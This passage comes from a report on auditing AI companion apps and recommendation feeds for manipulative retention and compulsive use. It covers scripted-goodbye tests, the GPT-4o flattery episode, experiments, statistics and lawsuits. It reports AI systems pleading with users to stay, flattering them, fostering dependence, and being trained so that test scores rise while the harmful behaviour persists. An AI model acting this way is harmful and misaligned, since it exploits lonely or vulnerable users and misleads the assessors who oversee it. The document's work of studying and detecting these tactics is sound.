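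These results are two years old and came from simulated users and feedback. They show that this kind of targeting can arise without anyone intending it, but not that it has arisen in any product. Later work found a similar pattern. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou trained models to win over simulated audiences, and on a social media task, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. Real users can also reward the wrong behaviour, and have favourably rated potentially disempowering conversations with Claude.

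At least one companion provider, Chai, has trained its models directly for engagement. Its researchers reported in 2023 that rewarding replies that kept users talking had lengthened the average conversation by up to 70%. Yet two years later, Chai had the lowest rate of manipulative replies to users' goodbyes among the five apps that produced any. Its models may have changed in between, but the comparison suggests that an engagement objective is not enough to infer a particular tactic.

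### The GPT-4o flattery episode

The clearest case in a real product began on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Within days, users posted examples of the model praising terrible ideas and endorsing a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

On 2 May, OpenAI said the update had combined several changes that each looked helpful on its own, including an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It added that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations might have made the flattery worse in some cases.

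OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, and the users who tried it in a small product test seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific launch test for flattery and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

OpenAI blamed thumbs-up ratings, not a target for time spent. These ratings record approval, and a company can sincerely collect them to improve its product. An assessor who searched a provider's files only for terms like "session length" would therefore have missed the signal that mattered here.

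### An order for the audit

Testing should start with scripted goodbyes because they take little effort and anyone with an account can send them. Two hundred per app is a reasonable start, spread across different characters, times of day, and free and paid accounts. If the companion tries to prolong the chat, the assessor should repeat the goodbye and count how many attempts it takes to get a plain farewell. The assessor should also record any notifications that arrive in the next few hours.

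The assessor can next test long conversations by keeping a set of test accounts active for a month and sending the same goodbye on days 1, 7 and 30. If pleas to stay rise from 10% of replies to 40%, the app is responding to the relationship, which the first test could not show. Between those days, the assessor can also look for requests for reassurance, unprompted messages and discouraging remarks about friends.

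The third step is to compare simulated users who differ in vulnerability, because an average can conceal targeting. Suppose that when users say goodbye, an app pleads with 80% of the recently bereaved to stay and 1% of everyone else, and 2% of its users are recently bereaved. A random sample of 200 goodbyes would contain about five pleas, which looks harmless. If the assessor instead runs 100 conversations as a recent widow and 100 as a married woman with the same job, hobbies and bedtime, the widow should receive about 80 pleas and the married woman about one.

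Simulated users also have weaknesses. *ChatBench* (2025) found that a simulator without special training failed to reproduce the mistakes people make when they answer questions with an AI's help. A simulated widow may likewise be too sensible, and say goodnight firmly when a real widow would waver. CompanionBench uses a simulator trained on real users' messages, which discloses more or less depending on how the companion has behaved. That is probably more realistic, but no simulator can show how a companion's plea affects a grieving person.

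The assessor should turn to the provider's records only after this, when it is clear what to ask for. If the widow's accounts received far more pleas, the assessor can request the companion's hidden instructions, what it stores about bereavement, and every signal used to reward the model, including approval ratings. Records of product tests may show whether the provider compared different goodbyes and why it chose the current ones. The assessor should also ask for any objections from the provider's own testers, since at OpenAI these were a better guide than its metrics.

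An outsider without legal powers has to stop after the third step. Goutbeek (2026), in *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, notes that many of the harms happen in private conversations and affect users unevenly, and proposes independent testing of companions modelled on Europe's crash-test ratings for cars. Tests using scripted goodbyes and matched users would suit such a scheme well. But the testers would have to keep changing the scripts, because Williams and colleagues showed that training can raise a model's test scores while leaving the harmful behaviour in place.

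### When warmth and manipulation use the same words

Providers can rightly object that a single message may not show whether a companion is kind or manipulative, because either could write the same sentence. When the parents of one woman interviewed for Breaking Up is Hard to Do opposed her going to a concert, her companion told her they might not understand how precious the experience was to her. A good friend might say that, and so might someone trying to come between her and her family. Goutbeek reports that GPT-5 suggested a follow-up in 99% of cases when users reported mental distress. INTIMA's definitions could count some of those suggestions as attempts to prolong the conversation, but a counsellor would ask follow-up questions too.

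The farewell experiment suggests that warmth and retention can be separated in practice. Its plain farewell was warm, since Jessie wished people "a calm and peaceful day", and they left after an average of 16 seconds. The reply that kept them longest, "one more thing", expressed no affection. So the assessor should pay less attention to how fond a message sounds than to whether it calls for a reply from someone who is leaving. "I enjoyed tonight, sleep well" doesn't, while a question, an unfinished story or a plea does.

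The user's messages can also help identify these tactics. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) distinguishes ordinary emotional support from reliance that becomes increasingly intense, compulsive, exclusive or autonomy-reducing. If a companion says "I'll miss you" to a man who chats twice a week and has plans for Saturday, there is little cause for concern. The same message is more worrying if he has just written that he cancelled those plans to stay in and talk, and the companion becomes more affectionate each time he cancels plans.

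Some adults want a clingy companion, and a man who sets up a jealous girlfriend character has asked for jealous goodbyes. The assessor can test whether the app stays within that request by dropping the role-play and writing, "I really do have to go now, I have work at six." If the companion keeps pleading with the assessor to stay, the role-play request no longer justifies it.

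## Testing whether heavy use is compulsive or wanted

A man who asks for a companion chatbot that acts jealous may want the behavior that keeps him talking, and many people who stay up watching a video feed may also want what keeps them watching. Viewing time can't distinguish these viewers from people who stay up watching after resolving to stop.

Time spent on an app is some evidence of compulsive use. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) compared TikTok users' survey answers with viewing histories they had donated, and found that the group with higher addiction scores watched for longer. But a difference between group averages doesn't help much in judging one person. To distinguish the nurse from the housebound man, who is happy with his six hours a day, an assessor needs evidence of what each of them wanted, preferably gathered when they weren't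 using the app.

### A model with two selves

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a feed to a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest who empties the bowl may love chips, or may be hoping somebody will take it away. A well-meaning host who keeps refilling it could be making the guest worse off.

In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to leave. Four quantities determine what happens:

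- **v** is the average value of an item to the reflective self, while it is still interested.
- **W** is the value of what the person could be doing instead.
- **q** is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- **p** is the chance that an item makes the impulsive self continue, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness".

The reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) items on average. After that, the impulsive self adds an average of p/(1 − p) more, which are worth nothing to the reflective self and use up time worth W each. This gives two formulas:

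session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If opening the app would have negative value, the reflective self doesn't open it. Suppose the nurse wants five clips. Each clip is worth 2 to her while she is interested, and the sleep she gives up to watch it is worth 1.

| Version of the feed | p | q | Clips watched | Value to the nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
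| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| Harder to stop | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| Much harder to stop | 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 | 2 |
| So hard to stop that she quits | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.875 | 8 | 8 |

Two of these feeds produce sessions of eight clips, but one is worth four times as much to her as the other. A provider that measures only session length cannot tell them apart. In the fourth row, she stays away because she knows she would watch 14 clips if she opened the app. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why heavy users sometimes quit abruptly. An assessor can also treat it as a warning sign when sessions get longer while fewer people open the app.

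The provider in this model tries to make users happy but goes wrong by assuming that people watch what they want to watch. Moreishness isn't always bad, because the user can gain from a moderate increase in p if the clips that are harder to stop watching are also better.

The model makes two simplifications that matter for real users. It leaves out habit, so a late night does not make the next one harder to resist, and it assumes that the reflective self can accurately predict how a visit will go.

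### Paying people to cut down and letting them set limits

For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Participants installed software that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers then randomly assigned two treatments.

One treatment paid people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. They still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. Cutting down evidently made it easier to keep use low, which suggests that part of the original use was habit.

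The other treatment let people set a daily limit for each app, starting the next day. In most cases they could not override it immediately. Without being paid to, 78% set limits strict enough to restrict their use and kept them to the end. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to have the limits for three weeks. People who would pay to be locked out of free apps probably expect to use them more than they want to.

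The study's best-known result is that self-control problems cause 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. The estimate comes from an economic model fitted to the experiment. It is more than twice the measured effect of the limits, 22 minutes a day, because in the model giving in today also strengthens tomorrow's habit. Allcott and colleagues say that most alternative assumptions would make the estimate larger, but an assessor who wants a number that depends on fewer assumptions should use the 22 minutes.

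Even that number may not generalize. The surveys guided people through setting limits that matched their ideal use, and a switch hidden in a menu would probably have less effect. The experiment also took place early in the pandemic and did not track TikTok as a separate app.

People differ widely around the average. In a later policy brief, *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. They also stress that people can overuse a product and still gain from it overall. They put the average loss from overuse at $4.62 over three weeks, or about 22 cents a day.

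### Users who wish a platform did not exist

Some people use a platform willingly but would still prefer that nobody had it. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) asked more than 1,000 American college students how much money they would need to deactivate an app for four weeks. The students knew their answers could determine whether they received a real offer.

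TikTok users wanted an average of $55 to leave the platform by themselves, and Instagram users wanted $47. But TikTok users were willing to pay $24, and Instagram users $6, to have every participant at their university leave along with them. Of the current users, 60% on TikTok and 46% on Instagram placed a negative value on the platform's existence. These shares depend on how researchers ask, since 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said they preferred a world without the platform when asked directly.

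Most people who keep using a platform they wish their whole network would leave are probably not doing so compulsively. Fear of missing out was their most common reason for staying, given as the main reason by 76% of such users on Instagram and 40% on TikTok. A student who checks Instagram because her friends arrange everything there may be acting on her considered wish, given what her friends do, and a personal time limit would be of little use to her. People can feel the same way about luxury goods, which few owners use compulsively. A related survey in the Becker Friedman Institute's *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* found that 44% of people who had bought themselves luxury brands would prefer a world without those brands.

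An assessor can use such results to answer a provider who claims that people must benefit from an app because they use it, but the results do not show that anyone has tried to stop and failed.

### Engagement against stated preferences

A feed can also show people content they don't want. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* tested this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, the researchers collected the first ten tweets selected by Twitter's engagement-based ranking and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the person, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see more like it.

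Users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological set. So the study does not prove that people dislike engagement ranking. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking increased time on the platform, but that measure alone would not have revealed users' dissatisfaction with the political tweets.

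The researchers then reordered the tweets by users' answers. The resulting timeline was less angry and less partisan, mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the user's political opponents. Giving people what they say they want may therefore make a feed more one-sided.

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found a wider gap among young adults. The news feeds participants built themselves resembled an engagement-maximising feed less than randomly ordered feeds did. Some participants may have picked worthier stories because they knew researchers would see their choices. An assessor can reduce that problem by letting people choose privately and then use the feed they chose for a week.

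### Four tests an assessor can run

These experiments suggest four tests that an assessor could run on a panel of volunteers who share their usage records.

| Test | Result that suggests compulsive use | Result that suggests wanted use |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted and desired use against actual use | Repeatedly using the app for much longer than desired | Actual use close to desired use, however high |
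| Demand for self-imposed limits | Setting strict limits and keeping them for weeks | Knowing about the limits and seeing no need for them |
| Ratings after a delay | Lower ratings the next day for longer sessions | Ratings that stay level or rise with session length |
| Choices before a session | Choosing a restricted version, abandoning it midway and regretting that later | Making the same choice before and during the session, or being glad of the change |

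The assessor should compare how long people use the app with how long they expected to and how long they would like to. Predictions alone miss people who correctly expect to use it more than they want to. In the Digital Addiction experiment, the control group underestimated its future use by only 6.1 minutes a day, about 4%, although participants' demand for limits on their use pointed to a much larger problem. Suppose a user would like to watch for 10 minutes, expects to watch for 35 and actually watches for 40. The five-minute error suggests she is slightly too optimistic, but the 30-minute gap between what she wants and what she does is the evidence of compulsive use, especially if it recurs on most nights.

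**Demand for limits.** The panel should be able to set limits for the following day, with the same guidance that Allcott and colleagues gave. People who decline are harder to interpret, because some are content and others don't recognise that they have a problem. The assessor can learn more by adding a short wait before anyone can override a limit, as the original experiment did for some participants, with waits of two, five or 20 minutes. Someone who still wants the app after the wait may have a good reason, while someone who has lost interest was probably responding to a passing temptation. The assessor can use break reminders in a similar way. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that if people often leave as soon as a reminder appears, the content was probably keeping them past the point where they wanted to stop.

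**Ratings after a delay.** The assessor should ask users the next day whether a session was worth the time, and should sample both short and long sessions. Kleinberg and colleagues recommend comparing the ratings with session length. If ratings rise with session length up to 20 minutes and then fall, people value the content but find it hard to leave. A low rating by itself may only mean that the videos were dull.

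**Choices made before a session.** Lukoff, Rao and colleagues (2023) built SwitchTube, a YouTube app with two modes, one opening on a search box and the other on recommendations. They tested it for three weeks with 46 Americans who wanted to change how they used YouTube. Being able to switch between modes made participants feel more in control and more satisfied, and their viewing matched their goals better.

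Some people liked to search for what they needed and explore afterwards, so switching to recommendations was not always a lapse. An assessor should therefore check how people rate a session after they switch. The same method works for single features. If people turn autoplay off for the next day whenever they are asked in the morning, but turn it back on at midnight, autoplay is probably exploiting a lapse.

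People want to change what they watch as well as how long they watch, and a user may watch for as long as she intended but still regret what she watched. In a separate survey of 606 YouTube users by Lukoff and colleagues, about half were trying to change their use or planned to within a month. About half of their goals concerned watching different things, such as more educational videos, and only about a third concerned watching less.

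None of these experiments establishes a cut-off for calling one person's use compulsive. An assessor should look for agreement between tests and report both the average result across the panel and how much results vary. The case that the nurse's use is compulsive would be strong if she wanted 10 minutes, kept a strict limit for a month and rated her long nights poorly. The housebound man would want six hours, watch for six hours and see no reason to change.

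### Which tests work for companions

Desired use can be compared with actual use for companions in much the same way. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) already asks users whether they spend more time with their companion than they first intended. People can also decide before a conversation when they want it to end. A goodbye gives similar evidence of when a user wants to stop, without a survey. In the farewell experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, all the extra chatting came after the user had said goodbye.

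Limits are harder to interpret because the widow may refuse one for fear of losing the companion halfway through a conversation about her husband, even if she wishes she went to bed earlier. A limit that lets her finish the conversation would be a fairer test. The question about everyone leaving together is of little use for studying a private companion, since she misses no social event by closing the app.

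Delayed ratings need to cover weeks, because a companion's appeal changes. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal workings to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. People rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale in the first session, but only four points more engaging by the twentieth. Yet people grew sadder over the month when conversations ended, and the increase was steeper with the warmer versions.

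Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" separating from "liking", a pattern also seen in addiction. They found that 23% of participants wanted the AI more while liking it less. Another 45% both wanted and liked it more, as you would expect with ordinary enjoyment. Among every 11 people who discussed emotional topics with a warmer version, about one more showed the worrying pattern of wanting it more but liking it less than among 11 people who discussed politics with a colder version. The month of conversations with warmer versions had no detectable benefit for emotional or social health.

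This is a good reason to rate companions repeatedly, but it doesn't measure compulsive use. The researchers set the schedule, so nobody could stay longer than they wished. People can also feel sad at the end of something they were right to enjoy.

Researchers can also test what a companion is worth to someone by taking it away for a while. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Relative to the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely by about 0.10 standard deviations and met more people in person, but its emotional state did not change significantly. People who had spent more time with AI each day gained no more from the break than lighter users, which is further evidence that hours of use are a poor guide to whether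 the use is compulsive or wanted.

However, 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and all had agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, so the most attached users may never have signed up. The result also does not show that participants had lost control, because they could have used AI as much as they intended without noticing that it made their lives lonelier.

### Can an assessor trust what people say they want?

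Regret is easy to report, and people may say they waste time online because it sounds responsible. Zhao and colleagues give a reason to doubt such reports. Two weeks after the break, the group that had given up AI for longer reported using it significantly less than the other group, but the usage records that some participants shared showed no significant difference.

Limits are better evidence because people who set them give up access to something they enjoy. Critics of earlier experiments have argued that people accept such restrictions out of confusion or to please researchers. Allcott and colleagues reply that their participants kept limits for 12 weeks, and that those who used them also tended to show other signs of wanting more self-control. A separate method, based on how people valued the payments for cutting down, produced an even larger estimate of self-control problems. This evidence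 answers the charge of confusion fairly well, but the guidance on setting limits may still have encouraged some people to set them.

The assumption that the reflective self is the true one is harder to defend, and Kleinberg and colleagues adopt it without trying to prove it. A man who resolves every Sunday to watch only documentaries, then happily watches comedies all week, may have an unrealistic idea of himself. His resolution might come from guilt or from what his family thinks of comedies.

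An assessor can allow for this by giving people what they asked for and then checking whether they still want it. If the man tries a month of documentaries and goes back to comedies with relief, his Sunday resolution was a poor guide to what he wants. The nurse's wish is much harder to dismiss as guilt if she spends a month going to bed on time and then asks to keep her limit.

In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), some users credit chatbots with helping them manage depression and loneliness, and one sometimes prefers a chatbot because it won't judge or abandon them. An assessor has no good reason to assume that they are mistaken, but their current satisfaction may not reflect harms that develop slowly. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because people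 had less contact with other humans. The researchers adjusted for dropout but did not assign anyone to use a companion, so growing unhappiness may have led some people to use one more.

Lower wellbeing would not make the use compulsive. Suppose the lonely man spends as many evenings with his companion as he says he wants to, sees no need for a limit, and is still glad of those evenings weeks later. The assessor should then accept that his use is wanted, even if his friends are right that it is bad for him. A case against the provider would need evidence that it manipulated him into wanting those evenings or caused him a kind of harm that the law covers.

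## Showing that a tactic changes behaviour and harms vulnerable adults

To blame a provider for how the lonely man spends his evenings, an assessor must link them to something the provider did. To show that the provider exploited his loneliness, the assessor must also show that the tactic works better on lonely people than on others, or harms them more when it works. A message that keeps everyone talking for the same two extra minutes may be manipulative, but its effect doesn't depend on loneliness.

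A tactic can affect two people equally but harm only one of them. For example, autoplay might make a nurse and her neighbour each lose 20 minutes of sleep when the neighbour is on holiday but the nurse has to measure out drugs at seven the next morning.

### A hold-out test on lonely users

A hold-out test can show whether a tactic works better on one group than another. In an invented example, a companion app answers goodbyes with a message that encourages people to stay. The provider asks 200,000 adult users a few questions about loneliness, then randomly splits them into two arms of 100,000. For a month, one arm still gets the message and the other gets a plain goodbye. The standard deviation of daily use between people is 40 minutes.

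| Group | People in each arm | Extra minutes a day with the message | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100,000 | 2.0 | 0.18 | 1.6 to 2.4 |
| Less lonely nine tenths | 90,000 | 1.5 | 0.19 | 1.1 to 1.9 |
| Loneliest tenth | 10,000 | 6.5 | 0.57 | 5.4 to 7.6 |

The standard error measures how far chance is likely to move a result. Here it is 40 × √(2 ÷ people in each arm), so it is larger for the smaller group. The gap between the two groups is 5 minutes, with a standard error of √(0.19² + 0.57²), or about 0.6. The gap is more than eight times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

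Because users received the message at random, the assessor can conclude that it caused the extra minutes and that it had a greater effect on the loneliest tenth. But loneliness was not randomly assigned, and the loneliest users may also be younger or more often awake at two in the morning. One of those differences could explain why the message affects them more.

The test has to be large. With 1,000 people in each arm, the standard error of the gap would be about 6 minutes, which is larger than the gap itself. The provider would need about 11,000 people in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting the gap, and few outsiders can recruit that many.

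The provider also has to measure loneliness well, because a careless measure of vulnerability makes a product look less exploitative than it is. Suppose the provider uses software instead of the questionnaire to pick out the loneliest tenth from their messages, and half of the picks are wrong. The message would then appear to add 4 minutes for that group and 1.8 for everyone else, so the measured gap would shrink from 5 minutes to 2.2.

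Searching through many groups can turn up a difference that isn't real. Someone who makes twenty independent comparisons at the 5% significance level has a 64% chance of finding at least one significant gap even if the message affects everybody equally. The assessor should insist that the provider name the groups before anyone sees the results.

### What the gap leaves open

The provider might reply that lonely users say goodbye more often. If they do so four times a day and other people once, each message adds about a minute and a half in both groups. Lonely users would still lose more time overall, but they would be no more susceptible to any one message. The assessor should therefore ask for the effect per goodbye as well as per day.

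The figures are not evidence of intent, since they would be the same whether a manager targeted lonely people or the model learned the wording in training. But a provider that has seen the figures and keeps the message can no longer claim ignorance.

An extra 6.5 minutes does not in itself show harm, since lonely users may have enjoyed them. To find out whether the message harmed users, the provider would have to run a longer test, measure sleep, missed work and time with friends, and ask people whether they had wanted to stay. Even that test could miss rare harm. If one user in 10,000 reaches a serious crisis each year and the message doubles that risk, a year-long test with 100,000 users in each arm would produce about 20 cases in one arm and 10 in the other. If the message had no effect, 30 cases would still split at least that unevenly about one time in ten.

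### Relief in the short term

The published trials of companions are much smaller, and most test a chatbot as a whole. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), people spent 15 minutes with a chatbot, with another person, on YouTube or doing nothing. Average loneliness fell by about a fifth among the 54 people who knew they were talking to a chatbot, and by about as much among the 46 who talked to a person. YouTube made no significant difference, and people who did nothing became lonelier. In a longer experiment, 314 people completed a week of daily chats, which consistently reduced their loneliness.

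These results are good evidence that companions relieve loneliness on the day, but they cannot show whether someone who talks to one for a year ends up less lonely, or whether another activity would have helped more. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes a trial that randomly assigned university students to a supportive chatbot, a student they didn't know, or a journal. Loneliness fell most among those paired with another student, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports that the human pairs in what appears to be the same trial had met briefly in person beforehand. This may have given them an advantage.

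A chatbot can apparently help people without pressing them to stay. Flourish was the app that produced no manipulative replies in the farewell audit, and *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports preliminary evidence from a randomised trial that it improved users' wellbeing.

### Trials lasting weeks

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports one of the first long trials of chatbot use, run jointly by MIT and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. Over the four weeks, participants became slightly less lonely and spent less time with other people. But Fang and colleagues acknowledge that, because every group used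 a chatbot, holidays or the season could explain both changes.

The trial is better known for finding that people who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier, less sociable and more emotionally dependent on it. The researchers assigned the voice and the topic, but participants chose how long to talk, so this finding is only a correlation. Usage was also low, averaging 5.3 minutes a day overall and 28 for the heaviest user.

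The engaging voice is the part of the trial most like a tactic. People used it for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for text. Among people with equal use, those who used the engaging voice were less emotionally dependent than those who used text. But comparing people with equal use is a questionable way to judge a design that increases use, because it leaves out any harm done by the extra minutes. An assessor should compare everyone assigned to one version with everyone assigned to the other. Participants who started out highly dependent ended up less dependent with the engaging voice than with text.

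In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) studied ordinary use alongside the trial. They used software to analyse more than 3 million conversations and surveyed 4,076 users. Most people used ChatGPT in fairly neutral or practical ways, while a small number had a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. Very heavy use was again associated with signs of dependence, but a usage study cannot show whether ChatGPT caused them.

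Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) came closer to a hold-out test by varying a single tactic, flattery. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, they assigned 1,364 American adults either to use no AI or to discuss personal matters for three weeks with an AI that affirmed their views, challenged them or stayed neutral. People felt more understood by the affirming AI and felt better after talking to it. By the end, its users were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent as much time with other people.

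That is a small loss, well short of significant harm in the legal sense. But users would probably not avoid it on their own. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 other people try all three versions, 54.6% wanted to continue with the affirming one.

The largest of these trials, by Kirk and colleagues, measured mood before and after each conversation and health over the month. Warmer companions lifted people's mood slightly more than colder ones, but the effect shrank over the weeks. People who discussed emotional topics finished with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. They did about as well as 1,506 people in a separate study who had talked to the AI only once. This suggests that a month of confiding in the AI did little to help them, rather than harming them, though people were not randomly assigned between the two studies.

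In the experiment in which ChatGPT users gave up AI, Zhao and colleagues found that the group with the longer break was still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely two weeks after the break ended. The break also reduced loneliness more among people who had held their accounts for longer. That fits an effect that builds up slowly, but early adopters may differ from other users in many ways.

Few researchers have followed people long enough to measure long-term effects. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 32 randomised trials that found short-term relief from depression and anxiety but no significant long-term effect. Most of those trials followed participants for eight weeks or less.

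### How a companion can relieve loneliness and deepen it

Suppose the widow's loneliness falls by seven points for the evening each time she chats with her companion. She also stops ringing her sister, and her loneliness before each chat rises by one point a month. After a year, she is 12 points lonelier before each chat than she was at the start, and the chat still lowers her loneliness by seven. A survey before and after each chat would record relief every night that year. The relief may even be why she opens the app instead of ringing her sister.

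A high rate of loneliness among companion users doesn't show that companions cause loneliness, because lonely people may be more likely to use them, just as people with headaches are more likely to take painkillers. Suppose a companion app has no effect on loneliness, a fifth of adults are lonely, and 10% of lonely adults use the app compared with 2% of other adults. Then 56% of its users would be lonely, compared with 19% of adults who don't use it.

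Headlines often suggest that companion systems cause harm before this has been shown. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower wellbeing among people with limited social networks who turn to companions for emotional support. The companions may have contributed, but people also look for support when they already feel bad.

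Surveying the same people repeatedly helps because it shows which change came first. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, greater social use of chatbots predicted more loneliness later. When they used a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected. They urge caution because the analysis was exploratory. An event such as a divorce could also increase both loneliness and chatbot use, at different speeds.

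*Living with AI Companions*, a year-long study of Character.AI users, has a similar weakness. It measured wellbeing and contact with other people in the same follow-up survey, so it cannot show which fell first.

Together, the trials give an assessor reasonable grounds to say that some designs increase attachment without improving health. They do not show that companions make the average adult seriously ill. Most lawsuits are about people in crisis, but most of the trials recruited from the general population and excluded or missed such people.

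### Lawsuits by and for adults

In November 2025, two legal groups filed seven suits against OpenAI in California, six of them about adults. One concerned Zane Shamblin, who died by suicide at 23 after long conversations with ChatGPT. Allan Brooks, a Canadian in his forties, brought another, saying that the chatbot had persuaded him he had made a world-changing mathematical discovery. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o's safety testing and designed the model to create emotional dependence through memory, flattery and imitated empathy.

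The legal reporter Carroll (2026), in *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt*, describes a later suit by a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), one of the groups behind the earlier cases, announced three more. One is about the death of a 15-year-old. In the other two, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works are suing in their own names over alleged harm to their mental health.

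Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that California's courts have combined many of the private cases into one coordinated proceeding. Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI that month, so with Florida's earlier suit, similar claims are before nine state courts. The eight attorneys general cite flattery and imitated emotion as evidence that OpenAI tries to manipulate users and build dependency, though their complaints emphasise children in particular.

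All of these claims are allegations. Coordinating the cases only organises them. The main recent ruling in Florida's suit was about which court should hear it, and did not decide whether ChatGPT had hurt anyone. A federal judge sent the suit back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

OpenAI called the cases filed in November 2025 heartbreaking and said it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support. It has given fuller legal answers in other kinds of case. In the suit over the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine, it denied causing his death. It pointed to his earlier suicidal thoughts and said that he had misused the product and that ChatGPT had directed him to help more than 100 times. In a suit over a 2025 mass shooting, it argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned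 and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

OpenAI could make the same arguments about an adult who became dependent, that the illness came first and that nobody could have foreseen the outcome. The second argument is weaker if the person kept telling the chatbot about their distress.

### Proving the cause in one person's case

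A plaintiff has to prove that the chatbot can cause this kind of harm and that it did so in their case. In California, the chatbot must have been a substantial factor in the harm, but it doesn't have to be the only one. Experimental trials help mainly to prove that a chatbot can cause such harm.

Results from Kirk and colleagues illustrate how hard it is to show that a design affected a particular person. They imply that roughly 27% of people who discussed emotional topics with a warmer companion came to want it more while liking it less, compared with 18% of those who discussed politics with a colder one. The 9-point difference means that the warmer companion and emotional topics account for about a third of the cases in the first group, so any one of those people would probably have shown the pattern anyway. Civil courts generally ask whether something is more likely than not, and statistics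 alone would meet that standard only if a design more than doubled the risk. Even if causation were proved, wanting a companion more while liking it less isn't an injury.

Personal records can provide stronger evidence by showing the order of events. If a plaintiff with bipolar disorder slept normally until the chatbot began endorsing his delusions, and then stopped sleeping, that order supports his claim. If he had already stopped sleeping when the long conversations began, the conversations may have been a symptom of mania, although the chatbot could still have made the mania worse.

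His diagnosis makes it more plausible that flattery affected him badly, but it also gives the company another explanation for his breakdown. American courts do not let a defendant escape liability just because the victim was unusually fragile, though the plaintiff still has to prove that the defendant was at fault and contributed to the harm.

The attorneys general have an easier task because their main claim is that OpenAI misled consumers about safety, so they may not have to show what caused any particular person's breakdown. An assessor applying the AI Act's ban can rely on harm that is reasonably likely, even if it has not occurred.

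Unlike outside researchers, private plaintiffs can demand the company's own experiments if their cases go forward. A large hold-out test that compared distress among vulnerable users who were and were not exposed to a suspect behaviour would be stronger evidence about that behaviour than any trial published so far.

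## Choosing a remedy that respects adult choice

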